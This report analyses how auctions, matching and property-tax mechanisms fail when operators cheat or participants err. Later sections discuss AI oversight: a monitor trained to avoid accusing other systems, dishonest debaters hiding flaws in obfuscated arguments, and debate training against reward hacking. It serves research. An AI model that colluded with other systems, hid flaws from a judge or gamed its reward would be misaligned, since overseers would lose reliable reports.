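Akbarpour and Li imagine an auctioneer who telephones the bidders one at a time. She can lie to each about the others, but only if everything that each bidder observes could have happened under the rules with some other set of rival bids. They call such a departure from the rules safe. In a second-price auction, charging 99 dollars to a winner who bid 100 is safe, because the second-highest bid could have been 99, but charging 101 isn't. A mechanism is credible if the operator can't gain from any safe departure.

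The definition covers more than false prices. A broker who has promised to pass on a seller's price for a 10% commission can instead quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference.

Akbarpour and Li then prove a trilemma. An auction is static if each bidder acts once, without knowing the other bids, and strategy-proof if honest bidding is a dominant strategy. They consider auctions that maximise expected revenue and charge only the winner, with bidders whose values are independent and drawn from the same distribution. No such auction can be static, strategy-proof and credible at once, and each pair of these properties identifies one familiar format.

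| Format, with the best reserve price | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids, winner pays the second-highest | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sealed bids, winner pays her own | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending auction | No | Yes | Yes |

Honest bidding is a dominant strategy only if the winner's payment depends on other people's bids, as it did in the piano auction. In a sealed-bid auction, the auctioneer sees all of those bids before she announces the price, and the winner sees none of them. The auctioneer can therefore replace the real bids with whichever possible bids would make the winner pay most. She loses this opportunity only if the payment depends on the winner's bid alone, but then the winner has a reason to bid less than her value.

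An ascending auction avoids the problem because the auctioneer never learns how high the winner would have gone. In the earlier example, values lie between 0 and 100 and the best reserve price is 50. One bidder drops out at 70, and the auctioneer considers pretending he is still in and asking the other bidder for 71. Her value lies between 70 and 100, so there is one chance in thirty that she leaves. The auctioneer would gain 1 if she stays and lose a sale at 70 if she leaves, an average loss of about 1.37. At a price of 30, the same trick would gain 0.56 on average, so the result requires the right reserve price. Christie's and Sotheby's can legally call out invented bids, known as chandelier bids. In the model, the risk of losing the sale deters an auctioneer from doing this above the reserve.

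Even the first-price auction's place in the table depends on what the seller can hide. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) considers sellers whose costs are private. Such a seller can approach bidders in turn and, after hearing from the others, tell the last one that the reserve is higher than it is. The bidder can't tell that this is false, because a seller with high costs would honestly have set a high reserve. When the seller's costs are private, no revenue-maximising first-price auction is credible, although publicly announcing the reserve restores credibility.

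### Why sealed second-price auctions are rare

*Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?* (Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn 1990), published thirty years before the trilemma, gives two main reasons. Bidders fear that the auctioneer will cheat, and they fear that others will use an honest bid against them. Suppose a builder whose cost is 60 bids 60 and wins the contract at 90, the next-lowest bid. If his bid becomes known, his subcontractors and the union learn that he will make a profit of 30, and they can demand a share of it.

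These two fears pull in opposite directions, since publishing the bids would expose a cheating auctioneer and also every bidder's costs.

Rothkopf (2007) later listed *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*. That process extends the second-price rule to many items by charging each winner the value that the other bidders lose because she takes part. Besides cheating and disclosure, his reasons include heavy computation, low revenue, and the chance for losing bidders to profit by colluding. In *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice*, Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg (2022) count more than 8,000 papers on auctions that let people bid on packages of items, many of them proposing new designs, but find only three main variants in use.

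The rarity of second-price auctions alone is weak evidence that bidders fear cheating, because habit and unfamiliarity would also keep the format rare. *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) documents that stamp dealers had used second-price rules for postal bids since the 1890s. Governments also use second-price principles in some spectrum sales. Perhaps bidders accept the format when they trust the seller or when outsiders can inspect the sale.

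### What American courts found about Google's auctions

Google sells search advertisements through a variant of the second-price auction. It multiplies each bid by a measure of quality that depends largely on how likely users are to click. The top advertiser then pays the lowest price per click that keeps it ahead of the runner-up. Suppose the top advertiser bids 10 dollars and has a 10% chance of a click, while the runner-up bids 8 dollars and has a 5% chance. Their scores are 1.0 and 0.4, so the top advertiser pays 4 dollars. If Google raises its estimate for the runner-up to 7.5%, the price rises to 6 dollars, even though neither bid has changed.

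In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in search text advertising. He described an adjustment of this kind, called squashing, as one of several "pricing knobs". The Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* quotes his finding that Google "in fact has profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level". He also found that Google raised prices in small steps to avoid complaints from advertisers and "took pains to make it virtually imperceptible", according to PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling*.

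Mehta was deciding whether Google had monopoly power, not whether it had broken a promise to advertisers about the formula. His findings therefore concern an operator that kept changing its rule without saying so, not one that invents bids under a fixed rule, though an advertiser who sees only its own price can't distinguish between them.

Google runs AdX, an exchange that auctions advertising space on other companies' websites, and also the program that publishers use to choose among exchanges. In a Virginia case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had illegally tied the two together and held monopolies in both markets. Her ruling covers several of Google's auction policies, including "Last Look", which let AdX see the best competing price before it bid. If a rival exchange offered $5 and an AdX buyer was willing to pay $8, AdX could win by bidding $5.01.

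The accusation closest to an invented bid comes from a separate lawsuit and is not a finding in either of these two rulings. Texas and other states alleged that a secret Google programme called Project Bernanke sometimes paid publishers based on the third-highest bid while charging the advertiser the second-highest. Google allegedly used the difference to raise its customers' bids in auctions they would otherwise have lost. Google has denied wrongdoing.

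Mehta's remedies ruling of September 2025 requires Google to disclose material changes to its search advertising auctions. In Virginia the government asked Brinkema to go further by making Google sell AdX and publish the code that makes the final choice among bids. She rejected both requests on 2 September 2026, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*. Google must instead connect its products to those of rivals on equal terms and stop favouring itself in bidding. The Department of Justice (2026), which called the outcome a significant victory, says Google also agreed to disclose how its auctions work.

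In an earlier brief, the Department of Justice had argued that only its structural proposals would work, because rules of conduct would require Google "to act contrary to its economic incentives" while the court supervised. Akbarpour and Li make the same point, although the Department was arguing one side of a lawsuit. Montoya (2026), a critic of the ruling, reports in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that the judge thought a break-up too complex and expected the conduct rules to serve the same purpose. Montoya adds that a monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance for six years, though the government had asked for fifteen. The government had also presented evidence that Google tended to replace an abandoned policy with a new one that favoured it.

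Higher courts may still change this. Google has appealed in the Virginia case, and in late October publishers were opposing its request to pause a related trial in New York (Law360, *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*). Both sides have appealed in the search case and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They also disagree about what the existing order means. Google complains that the enforcers' detailed measures go beyond what the judge intended (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

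### Open bids, sealed commitments and their limits

If all bidders announced their bids publicly and at the same time, the auctioneer would have nothing to misreport. But publishing bids exposes the builder's costs, and Germany's mobile companies used visible bids to divide a market. Publishing a bid also doesn't prove that it is genuine, because a seller can have a friend bid.

The ascending format is credible without any publicity, but its several rounds of bidding take too long for some advertising auctions, which must finish within milliseconds. An ascending auction can also discourage weaker companies from entering, as it did in the Dutch sale. Google's exchange instead moved to a first-price rule in 2019, so advertisers now have to work out how far below their true value to bid.

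Cryptography can partly solve this problem. In a deferred revelation auction, each bidder first publishes a scrambled version of her bid that she can't alter later, and the bidders unscramble their bids only after all of them are in. This stops the auctioneer from inventing a bid after seeing the others, but she could still plant several fake bids in advance. In the piano auction, where the real bids are 10 and 7, she might plant 9, 11 and 13, wait for the real bidders to reveal theirs, and then reveal only the 9. This raises the price from 7 to 9. She hides the 11 and 13 because either would beat the real winner. To deter this, bidders must put down a deposit for every bid and forfeit it if they don't reveal that bid. With a deposit of 5 that the auctioneer can't keep, hiding two fakes costs her 10, and the trick gains her only 2.

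The method avoids the trilemma by using two rounds instead of a static format. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) reports that researchers have extended it to any public broadcast channel and to a class of sales that includes selling several identical items to buyers who want one each. The extension requires assumptions about how bidders' values are distributed, and the auction isn't credible outside that class of sales.

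None of these methods helps when the rules give the operator discretion. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues describe procurement auctions in which the buyer can change its criteria after the bids are in, for instance by limiting the number of winning suppliers, and then recalculate who wins. This can be sensible, since a company may not know which criteria it can afford until it sees the prices. But a supplier can't tell whether the buyer changed the criteria for a reason like this or to favour a competitor.

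Reopening a sale can correct a mistake. At a 1922 auction of 70 building plots in Alameda, California, there was confusion about whether someone had offered $405,000 for the whole site, and the officials sold the plots separately for a total of $164,243.50. After an appeal, the seller accepted $350,000 for the whole site. A rule against revisiting the result would have prevented this correction as well as any abuse.

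### Bidders who pay too much and applicants who refuse funding

Suppose the operator is perfectly honest. The guarantee still assumes that participants find the strategy that the proof recommends, and many don't.

Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987) tested this in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*. They told each participant what an imaginary item was worth to them and paid the winner's profit in cash. In sealed second-price auctions, prices averaged 11% above what honest bidding would have produced, and practice didn't remove the excess. In ascending auctions, where the best strategy is to stay in until the price reaches one's value, prices soon settled near the prediction. Kagel and Levin (1993) later found that only about three in ten second-price bids were close to the bidder's value, while about six in ten were above it.

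Bidders learn this lesson slowly from experience because overbidding costs them little. Suppose a bidder with a value of 50 faces one honest rival whose value is anywhere from 0 to 100. If she bids 60 instead of 50, she loses money only when the rival bids between 50 and 60. Her average gain falls from 12.5 to 12, and the outcome is the same in nine auctions out of ten.

People make such errors when choosing their careers as well as in laboratory games for small sums. Many systems that match applicants to training places use a procedure called deferred acceptance. Applicants submit a ranked list, and a computer proposes each of them to their first choice. Every programme provisionally keeps the best applicants it has places for and rejects the rest, who move on to their next choice. Ranking programmes honestly is a dominant strategy for applicants. An applicant rejected by her first choice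 competes for her second on equal terms with those who listed it first, so she loses nothing by putting an unlikely favourite at the top.

Researchers usually can't tell whether an applicant's ranked list is honest, because they don't know what the applicant wants. In *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021) got around this by studying the Israeli match for graduate programmes in psychology, where some programmes were listed twice, with and without an unconditional scholarship. About 19% of the applicants who ranked such a programme either placed the unfunded version higher or left the funded one out, which is hard to explain as an honest preference.

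American studies of medical residents give similar rates using other methods. Rees-Jones (2018) surveyed 579 students, and 17% said that their submitted list differed from their true preferences. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) gave 1,714 students a similar matching task for money just after they had taken part in the real match, whose organisers advise everyone to be honest. In the task, 23% misreported their preferences.

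The rates measure how often people misreport, but the harm may be much smaller. In Israel, weaker applicants misreported more often, and many of them wouldn't have won a scholarship anyway. Some people who misreported may not have been confused. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2022) argue that people who dread disappointment may leave out an option they expect to lose, because listing it would raise their hopes. Such people understand the rules but care about something that isn't in the proof.

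### Mechanisms in which honesty is obviously best

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) explains why bidders make fewer mistakes in an ascending auction than in a sealed second-price auction, although the two have the same dominant strategy in theory. Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at the first point where it differs from any alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy.

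In an ascending auction, the bidder who values the piano at 7 can see what to do at each step without considering what others might bid. When the price is 5, leaving gives her exactly 0, while staying until 7 gives her 0 at worst. Once the price passes 7, staying can't give her more than 0. In a sealed auction, bidding 7 might gain her nothing, while bidding 9 might gain her almost 7 if her rivals bid next to nothing. To see that 9 is no better, she has to compare the two bids for each possible set of rival bids, as in the table in the opening section.

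Li tested the idea with groups of four people. In one pair of games, they divided up cash prizes in an order of priority. Everyone either submitted a ranked list from which a computer made the choices, or took a prize when their turn came. Both versions should give the same result if people want more money, but the result differed from that prediction in 36% of the games with lists and only 7% of the games with turns. Bids in second-price auctions were also much further from true values than exit prices in equivalent ascending auctions.

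Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2018) proved that, in general, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can produce a stable matching, the outcome that deferred acceptance produces. Obvious strategy-proofness also calls for mechanisms that run in steps, which are slower.

### Whether AI participants would err less

Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, ran more than a thousand auctions among language models of the GPT-4 generation. The models made many of the mistakes that people make, though they bid closer to theory in obviously strategy-proof formats. Explaining the argument for honest bidding in the prompt greatly improved their bids. Those models are now several generations old. An AI system that can prove theorems can follow that argument, so stronger models probably need less help.

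Systems that learn by trial and error have a different difficulty, because they get the same weak feedback as the human bidder who loses half a unit by overbidding. What they learn also depends on the auction format. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had simple learning programs bid against each other repeatedly. The programs drifted into low bids that looked like collusion in first-price auctions, but not in second-price auctions. The sealed first-price format that keeps the auctioneer honest can therefore encourage collusive-looking bids from such programs, at least when they aren't told what bid they needed to win.

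Better reasoning helps only if the system is pursuing the payoff that the proof assumes. A designer might promise an AI monitor 10 points for an accurate report and 0 for a false one. The points affect its behaviour if training has made it seek them, or if developers use them to train it further. Training may instead have taught it to write reports that evaluators like, or to avoid accusing other systems. Like the applicant who dreads disappointment, it would then act consistently, but on an aim that the proof doesn't assume. Greater ability reduces reasoning errors, but it also makes a system with a different aim better at pursuing that aim.

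For the mechanism to work, the AI system must also believe the operator. A developer who questions two AI systems separately can tell each one anything about the other, much like an auctioneer taking bids by telephone. Developers often have good reason to test models with invented scenarios, and a model that has learned this may discount a promised reward, just as a bidder who distrusts the auctioneer bids less.

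A developer can easily do a partial test of whether a mechanism works as designed by changing the promised rewards and seeing whether the reports change as the theory predicts. If a monitor gives the same honest report even when lying would earn a larger reward, that may be welcome, but the mechanism isn't causing the honesty.

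## Which administrative weak points recur

A weak point counts as recurring here only if the same kind of premise failed in both property taxation and auctions, someone documented the harm, and the failure caused the harm in a similar way in both. Many failures in the two fields look alike, but resemblance isn't enough, because anyone who collects enough stories will find some that are similar.

The causal condition excludes some cases that look similar. Cook County's assessors and New Zealand's auction officials both lacked good information about value. The assessors' poor estimates went straight into tax bills, whereas the New Zealand officials set no reserve price and lost money because few people bid.

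### Six weak points and how to tell them apart

Proxy measurement and operator departure are easy to confuse because a bad estimate looks the same from outside in both cases. In proxy measurement, a rule needs a quantity that nobody can observe, so a poor estimate is used instead. In operator departure, the operator bends or breaks the stated rule, from self-interest, pressure or neglect. The test is whether a diligent office with the same data would have made the same mistake. Any assessor might miss damp walls, but a diligent one would not have skipped reassessments as the New Orleans office did. Detroit had both problems. Home prices fell faster than its records changed, but Berry also notes that the city regularly assessed most of its homes at more than half of market value, which Michigan law forbids.

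Unenforced consequences are payments, penalties or forced sales that the incentives depend on but nobody enforces. This category overlaps with operator departure, because an operator who announces a penalty and never imposes it has also broken a promise. This report classifies each case by who escapes the rule, so a bidder who defaults and pays nothing is a case of an unenforced consequence, while an auctioneer who invents a bid is a case of operator departure.

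Participant error occurs when participants don't follow the strategy that is best for them according to the proof, as when a bidder offers more than an item is worth to her. If an over-assessed owner never appeals, the original mistake was still the assessor's, so her case belongs under unequal access to correction, which concerns who can get the operator's errors fixed.

One recurring weak point is that too few independent participants take part, or that participants coordinate with each other. Low bids can result from collusion, which benefits the bidders at the seller's expense when it succeeds, or from confusion, which usually hurts the bidder who makes the mistake. Switzerland's sale, in which the government allowed last-minute joint bids, is better evidence for this weak point than Germany's 1999 sale, which was a case of gaming rather than administrative failure.

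### The cases side by side

| Weak point | Best case in property tax | Best case in auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy measurement | Detroit, 2010: the average home sold was assessed at 11 times its price | No clear case among those described |
| Unenforced consequences | Taipei, 1978: 97% of owners declared 80% of the official value, apparently with little fear of a forced sale | Australia, 1993: bidders abandoned their highest bids without penalty |
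| Unequal access to correction | Cook County, 2021–23: homeowners contested 46% of assessments in the richest areas and 11% in the poorest | None |
| Thin or colluding participation | None | Switzerland, 2000: four bidders for four licences paid 20 euros per inhabitant |
| Operator departure | Cook County, 2015: the assessor's office announced a better valuation model and didn't use it | Google: a court found that it raised advertising prices in ways that were hard to notice |
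| Participant error | None | Laboratory second-price auctions: prices 11% above the honest level |

Of the recurring weak points, unenforced consequences have the best support across both fields. Taiwanese landowners and Australian bidders could both name a figure without being held to it, so the operator learned little from the figures. The cases differ somewhat, because Taiwan's law itself allowed the 20% discount.

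Operator departure also meets the test, though less securely. In both fields the operator acted at a step participants couldn't see, such as the computer code behind a valuation or the other bids in an auction. The court didn't find that Google had broken a promise about its formula. The Connecticut auctioneer who charged a customer his full bid did break his own rule, but the evidence is one man's recollection.

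The other four have good evidence in only one field, and the gaps have different explanations. Homeowners don't compete with one another, so an ordinary property tax doesn't depend on the number of participants, and it doesn't require strategy from them. A self-assessed tax does require strategy, but researchers can't see what land is worth to its owner, so they can't tell a mistaken declaration from a shrewd one. In auctions, the Dutch government ignored Versatel's complaint, but one case doesn't show that richer bidders get their errors corrected more often. A gap in the table therefore doesn't mean that a new mechanism is safe from that weak point.

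The weak points also make one another worse. Weak enforcement changes what participants report: landowners declare lower values when they doubt that a forced sale will go through. Thin participation can weaken enforcement. The Dutch government, for example, couldn't expel Telfort without ending its auction. Proxy measurement makes it easier for operators to hide departures from the design, because outsiders who don't know the true value can't easily tell a biased estimate from an honest mistake. Strengthening one part of a mechanism can also increase the harm from another, as when strict tax collection turned Detroit's bad assessments into foreclosures.

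### What repaired them

Deposits are the usual remedy for default, but they have to be large enough. In the American "C block" auction of mobile licences in 1995 and 1996, bidders paid a deposit of 1.5 cents per megahertz per resident (Fox and Bajari, 2013, *Measuring the Efficiency of an FCC Spectrum Auction*). For a 30-megahertz licence that came to 45 cents per resident, while winning bids averaged nearly 40 dollars per resident. Winners had ten years to pay, and many couldn't. The largest, NextWave, had bid 4.2 billion dollars. It protected its licences in bankruptcy court and, after settling with the government, sold some of them for billions.

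Better data and models greatly reduced measurement errors in Cook County. In Route Fifty's *How One County Fixed Its Broken Property Tax System* (2023), Kaegi said that paying closer attention to each home's location had removed about half of the earlier bias.

Published sales-ratio studies let outsiders check such claims. The Texas Comptroller publishes yearly results for the appraisal districts it studies, including the coefficient of dispersion, which is the average distance of the sales ratios from their median, as a percentage of that median. Suppose a town assesses two cheap homes at 120% of their prices and two expensive ones at 80%. The coefficient is 20%, and it would be the same if those percentages were reversed. The New York State Tax Department also reports on bias related to value, which would show which group the town over-assessed. These studies don't force anyone to fix the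 errors they reveal. Compliance with the profession's own guidance, the 2026 draft of the International Association of Assessing Officers' *Standard on Ratio Studies*, is voluntary.

Reserve prices limit the loss when few people bid, and Denmark's sealed bids helped to attract a newcomer. Ascending auctions reduce participants' mistakes and make it riskier for the seller to invent bids.

No remedy in the cases clearly fixed unequal access to correction. Filing an appeal in Cook County is already free, and better assessments didn't reduce the number of appeals.

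### Famous failures and convenient categories

These cases don't show how often mechanisms fail, because people are more likely to write about failures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 mechanisms fail, and researchers write up 80% of the failures but only 2% of the successes. A reader would then find 80 failures and 18 successes, and might conclude that 82% of mechanisms fail when the true figure is 10%.

Even a famous failure may have gone fairly well overall. Cave, an economist who studies spectrum policy, writes that an early second-price sale produced unexpectedly low prices in some bands but "was otherwise considered a success". The description fits New Zealand's 1990 sale. A weak point can also cause little trouble. Medicare's suppliers could refuse contracts without penalty, but most accepted them.

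The list of weak points was drawn up after reading about the failures, so the failures were likely to fit it. In the table, each of the two fields has a clear case for four of the six weak points. Each weak point is on the list because it appeared in at least one field, so exactly two had to appear in both (4 + 4 − 6 = 2). The number that recur is therefore not evidence of a pattern. The case for recurrence depends on how closely the causal paths match, which is a matter of judgement.

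The categories do exclude some failures, such as Medicare's median price, which was a design error, and New York City's unequal assessments, which followed from a policy choice. For a fairer test, researchers could set the definitions in advance and have two people independently classify a new sample of mechanisms, including successful ones.

### What the larger counts show

Property taxation has the best figures. Berry examined the 1,749 American counties in his data with at least 1,000 sales, and in 1,701 of them cheaper homes had higher assessments relative to price. Random variation in sale prices exaggerates that result, so he repeated the analysis using the median home value in each neighbourhood, a method that misses inequality within neighbourhoods. By that measure 1,193 counties, or 68%, were regressive, though the result was statistically significant in only 648. Another 172 counties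 had a significant bias in the opposite direction.

Berry thinks the true share of regressive counties lies between the two estimates. His sample included counties because they had enough sales, not because they had had scandals, so proxy measurement is a common problem. But its severity varies widely. In the middle half of counties, assessments explained between 25% and 67% of the variation in sale prices.

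The broadest available comparison of auctions with administrative awards, *Auction design and auction outcomes* (Koutroumpis and Cave, 2018), covers 371 spectrum auctions in 85 countries from 1994 to 2015. Every auction format raised more money per megahertz per inhabitant than beauty contests, first-come awards or other administrative awards. But officials who award licences on merit may charge little on purpose, so a lower price doesn't necessarily mean their method failed.

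The price comparison also leaves out licences that didn't sell. Koutroumpis and Cave mention that India's 2016 auction raised only 10% of the expected revenue because the regulator set very high reserve prices. The regulator apparently misjudged what the licences were worth to bidders, so proxy measurement can harm auctions too, although one sale is limited evidence.

Prices don't show whether the licences went to the companies that could use them best. For the C block auction, Fox and Bajari inferred how bidders valued licences from who won which ones, assuming no two winners could have gained by swapping. They estimated that four large regional licences would have produced 48% more value than the hundreds of small ones the government sold. But the auction did better than giving every licence to a different company, so it probably improved on the earlier lotteries.

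Renewable energy auctions provide a more direct measure of enforcement. Governments offer long-term payments to the wind and solar developers who ask for the least support, and the winners must then build their projects. In *Worth the wait*, Kitzing, Siddique and colleagues (2022) counted how many did and scored each country from 0 to 100 on how strictly it checked bidders, required deposits, monitored progress and punished failure.

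| Auctions | Strictness score | Winning projects | Share built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, onshore wind | 28 | 153 | 23.5% |
| France, solar | 31 | 225 | 72.7% |
| Netherlands, onshore wind | 31 | 166 | 74.7% |
| Netherlands, solar | 33 | 173 | 85.0% |
| Germany, solar | 40 | 354 | 87.4% |
| South Africa, wind and solar | 85 | 56 | 100% |

Countries with stricter rules completed more projects, but a three-point difference in strictness is unlikely to explain the whole gap of about 50 percentage points between German and Dutch wind. Germany gave community-owned wind farms special privileges, and some of them still had time to build. South Africa's deposits were about half the size of Germany's, but it also required signed commitments from each project's investors. Four countries are too few to separate these influences, and an earlier study (Bayer et al., 2018), cited by Kitzing et al.,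 found no systematic link between auction design and completion.

A larger database doesn't settle the question. *Policy relevant lessons from research on renewable energy auctions*, by Anatolitis, del Río and colleagues, uses records of 434 European auctions from 2011 to 2021, of which 377 required some financial guarantee from bidders. Most EU auctions after 2016 awarded a significant share of the capacity they offered, but there was too little information about whether projects were completed to draw firm conclusions. Results also vary from year to year. Energy Monitor reports that German solar auctions in 2022 attracted bids for only 2,897 of the 4,858 megawatts offered, and that a Danish tender in 2021 received no bids.

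Nobody appears to have counted how often mechanisms achieve in practice what was proved about them. The available studies measure fairness, price or completion, and most of the mechanisms they cover had no such proof.

### Six questions for any proposal

Without that count, an evaluator can't use the weak points to estimate the probability that a new mechanism will fail, but can still use them to decide what to investigate.

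- Proxy measurement: which quantity in the rule can nobody observe, and how would anyone discover that the estimate was wrong?
- Unenforced consequences: who carries out each payment or penalty, with what money and authority, and what happens if a participant refuses to comply?
- Unequal access to correction: who finds and fixes an error that harms someone who never complains?
- Thin or colluding participation: does the mechanism still work if the strongest participant leaves or two others coordinate?
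- Operator departure: which steps could the operator change without participants noticing, and what would it gain?
- Participant error: in a realistic trial, how many participants followed the recommended strategy, and how much did the others' mistakes change the result?

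## Debate between AI systems before a judge

Debate has been studied through both proofs and a growing number of experiments, so theorists' assumptions about judges can be compared with what judges do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train two AI systems of equal ability. One system gains whatever the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

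Suppose an AI system has written a program of 10,000 lines and claims that it never deletes a user's files. No judge has time to read it all. An opposing system replies that line 4,312 deletes them when the disk is full, and the argument moves to that line, which the judge can read. Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with time for only a short check can settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer would need an astronomically long time.

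Perfect play is a demanding assumption. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the opponent itself has to find the flawed step, which can take far more computing power than producing the flawed argument.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which one debater can quickly produce a dishonest argument that the other can't quickly refute. Suppose a system argues in 1,000 steps that a bridge is safe, and one step is wrong. Its opponent may have good reason to think the bridge is unsafe without knowing which step is wrong. If the opponent challenges a step at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. Otherwise, the judge sees it attack a sound step and rules against it.

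Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras responded with two protocols, or sets of debate rules. Doubly-efficient debate, from 2023, lets an honest debater with modest computing power compete with a dishonest one that has vastly more, and can require as little as one human judgment. But it covers fewer kinds of problem. When a claim splits into parts that split again, the debaters' work still grows with the total number of parts, which is usually far too large.

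Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol, avoids obfuscated arguments when a claim can be split into parts so that small errors in the parts don't overturn the whole claim. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof also shows only that every dishonest strategy has a reply that beats it, which may differ from one strategy to the next.

In October 2026 Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, removed both limitations for the same class of problems. Under their protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters on every question. The same property makes the second-price auction attractive, and it should also make the debaters easier to train.

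### Splitting a claim and sampling one part

The protocol gives the two debaters, Alice and Bob, different jobs. Alice defends an answer and Bob tests it.

1. Alice splits the claim into parts and states whether each part is true. A rule that everyone agreed on beforehand combines these answers, and the result must match Alice's claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the split is, meaning how easily errors in a few parts could overturn the result. If the sensitivity exceeds a fixed limit, Alice loses at once.
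3. Otherwise Bob picks one part at random, with odds that come from the same calculation. That part becomes the new claim, and Alice splits it in turn.
4. After a set number of levels, the judge decides the one small claim that remains. Alice wins if the judge agrees with Alice's answer to it.

Li and colleagues imagine an AI system that has done a study in social science and must defend a statistical assumption. People would accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Alice claims that two thirds of the papers meet both conditions, which would be 66 out of 99. If a majority don't, then at most 49 do, and Alice has given a false answer about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which answers are false. If he picks one of the 66 papers at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 1 in 4, of finding a false answer.

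If Alice claims only 50 of the 99 papers, one false answer is enough to reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. A split like this is too sensitive, so Alice loses.

The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, ρ. A set of parts is critical if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the overall result. Bob gives each part a weight so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1 and the total weight, which equals ρ, is as small as possible. He picks each part with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's claim is false, the parts with false answers form a critical set, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is about 3.9. Over *d* levels, a dishonest Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*.

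The argument about the bridge has a ρ of 1,000 because every step must be right. The protocol excludes such arguments, so Alice must find a sturdier argument for the same claim, and some true claims may not have one. The claim that a program never deletes files is a worrying case, since a single bad line makes it false, and many claims about software safety have this form.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that only asks the judge questions can do much better than theirs. A much better protocol would have to use knowledge of the judge's internal workings. For a human judge, that would mean something like reading the code behind human judgment, which Li and colleagues consider implausible.

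### What happens when the judge errs 1% of the time

The guarantee assumes that an honest Alice can find a split below the sensitivity limit at every level and answer each part correctly, that people can confirm the combining rule is valid, and that Bob samples as instructed. Above all, the proof models the judge as an oracle, which gives one fixed answer to each question. The judge in the proof can't be wrong, because proofs of this kind treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*.

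On that premise an honest Alice never loses, so a single loss proves dishonesty, however many times the debate runs. The following example, the author's own, shows how much depends on that premise. With a sensitivity limit of 4 and three levels, one run exposes a false claim 1 time in 64 in the worst case, so the operator repeats the debate and rejects the claim if Alice loses even once. The last column assumes that the judge wrongly faults an honest claim in 1% of runs, independently.

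| Runs | False claim rejected, with a perfect judge | Honest claim rejected, with a judge who errs in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1% |
| 64 | 64% | 47% |
| 191 | 95% | 85% |

Catching 95% of false claims takes 191 runs, but an honest Alice would fail at least one of those runs about 85% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar tradeoff in a model where the human checker can make mistakes. Each extra check makes a false claim more likely to be caught, but also makes a true one more likely to fail.

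The operator could allow a few losses. In 820 runs, an honest Alice would lose about 8 and a dishonest one about 21, so a limit of 13 losses would keep the chances of failing an honest Alice and of passing a dishonest one to around 5% each. But this works only if the operator knows the judge's error rate. If that rate is 2% instead of 1%, an honest Alice would lose about 16 runs and fail roughly three times in four.

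Repeating the debate doesn't correct an error that the judge always makes. Suppose the judge accepts every paper from one famous journal. If all of Alice's false answers concern that journal, the judge will side with her every time Bob challenges one.

### Training debaters to convince a weaker judge

Marie Buhl and colleagues used debate in a 2025 sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) says that the argument that debate training produces honest systems depends on debate supplying a reward signal that developers can trust. The argument also depends on assumptions about whether training reaches the equilibrium in the theory, whether it explores enough strategies on the way, and whether obfuscated arguments succeed. Most experiments have tested only how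 accurate the judge's verdicts are.

Early results were mixed. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about long stories. Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023, and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, had more success when the debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't. Some of that benefit probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found weaker and less consistent benefits in 2024 when the judge could see everything the debaters could.

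Kenton's group at Google DeepMind has since tested debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The group trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, and used the correct answers only to measure the results. In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution, the judge gave eight verdicts, and Alice's reward was the share that accepted it. In the debate version, Bob criticised the solution before the judge ruled and earned the remaining share, so if six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. One model played both Alice and Bob.

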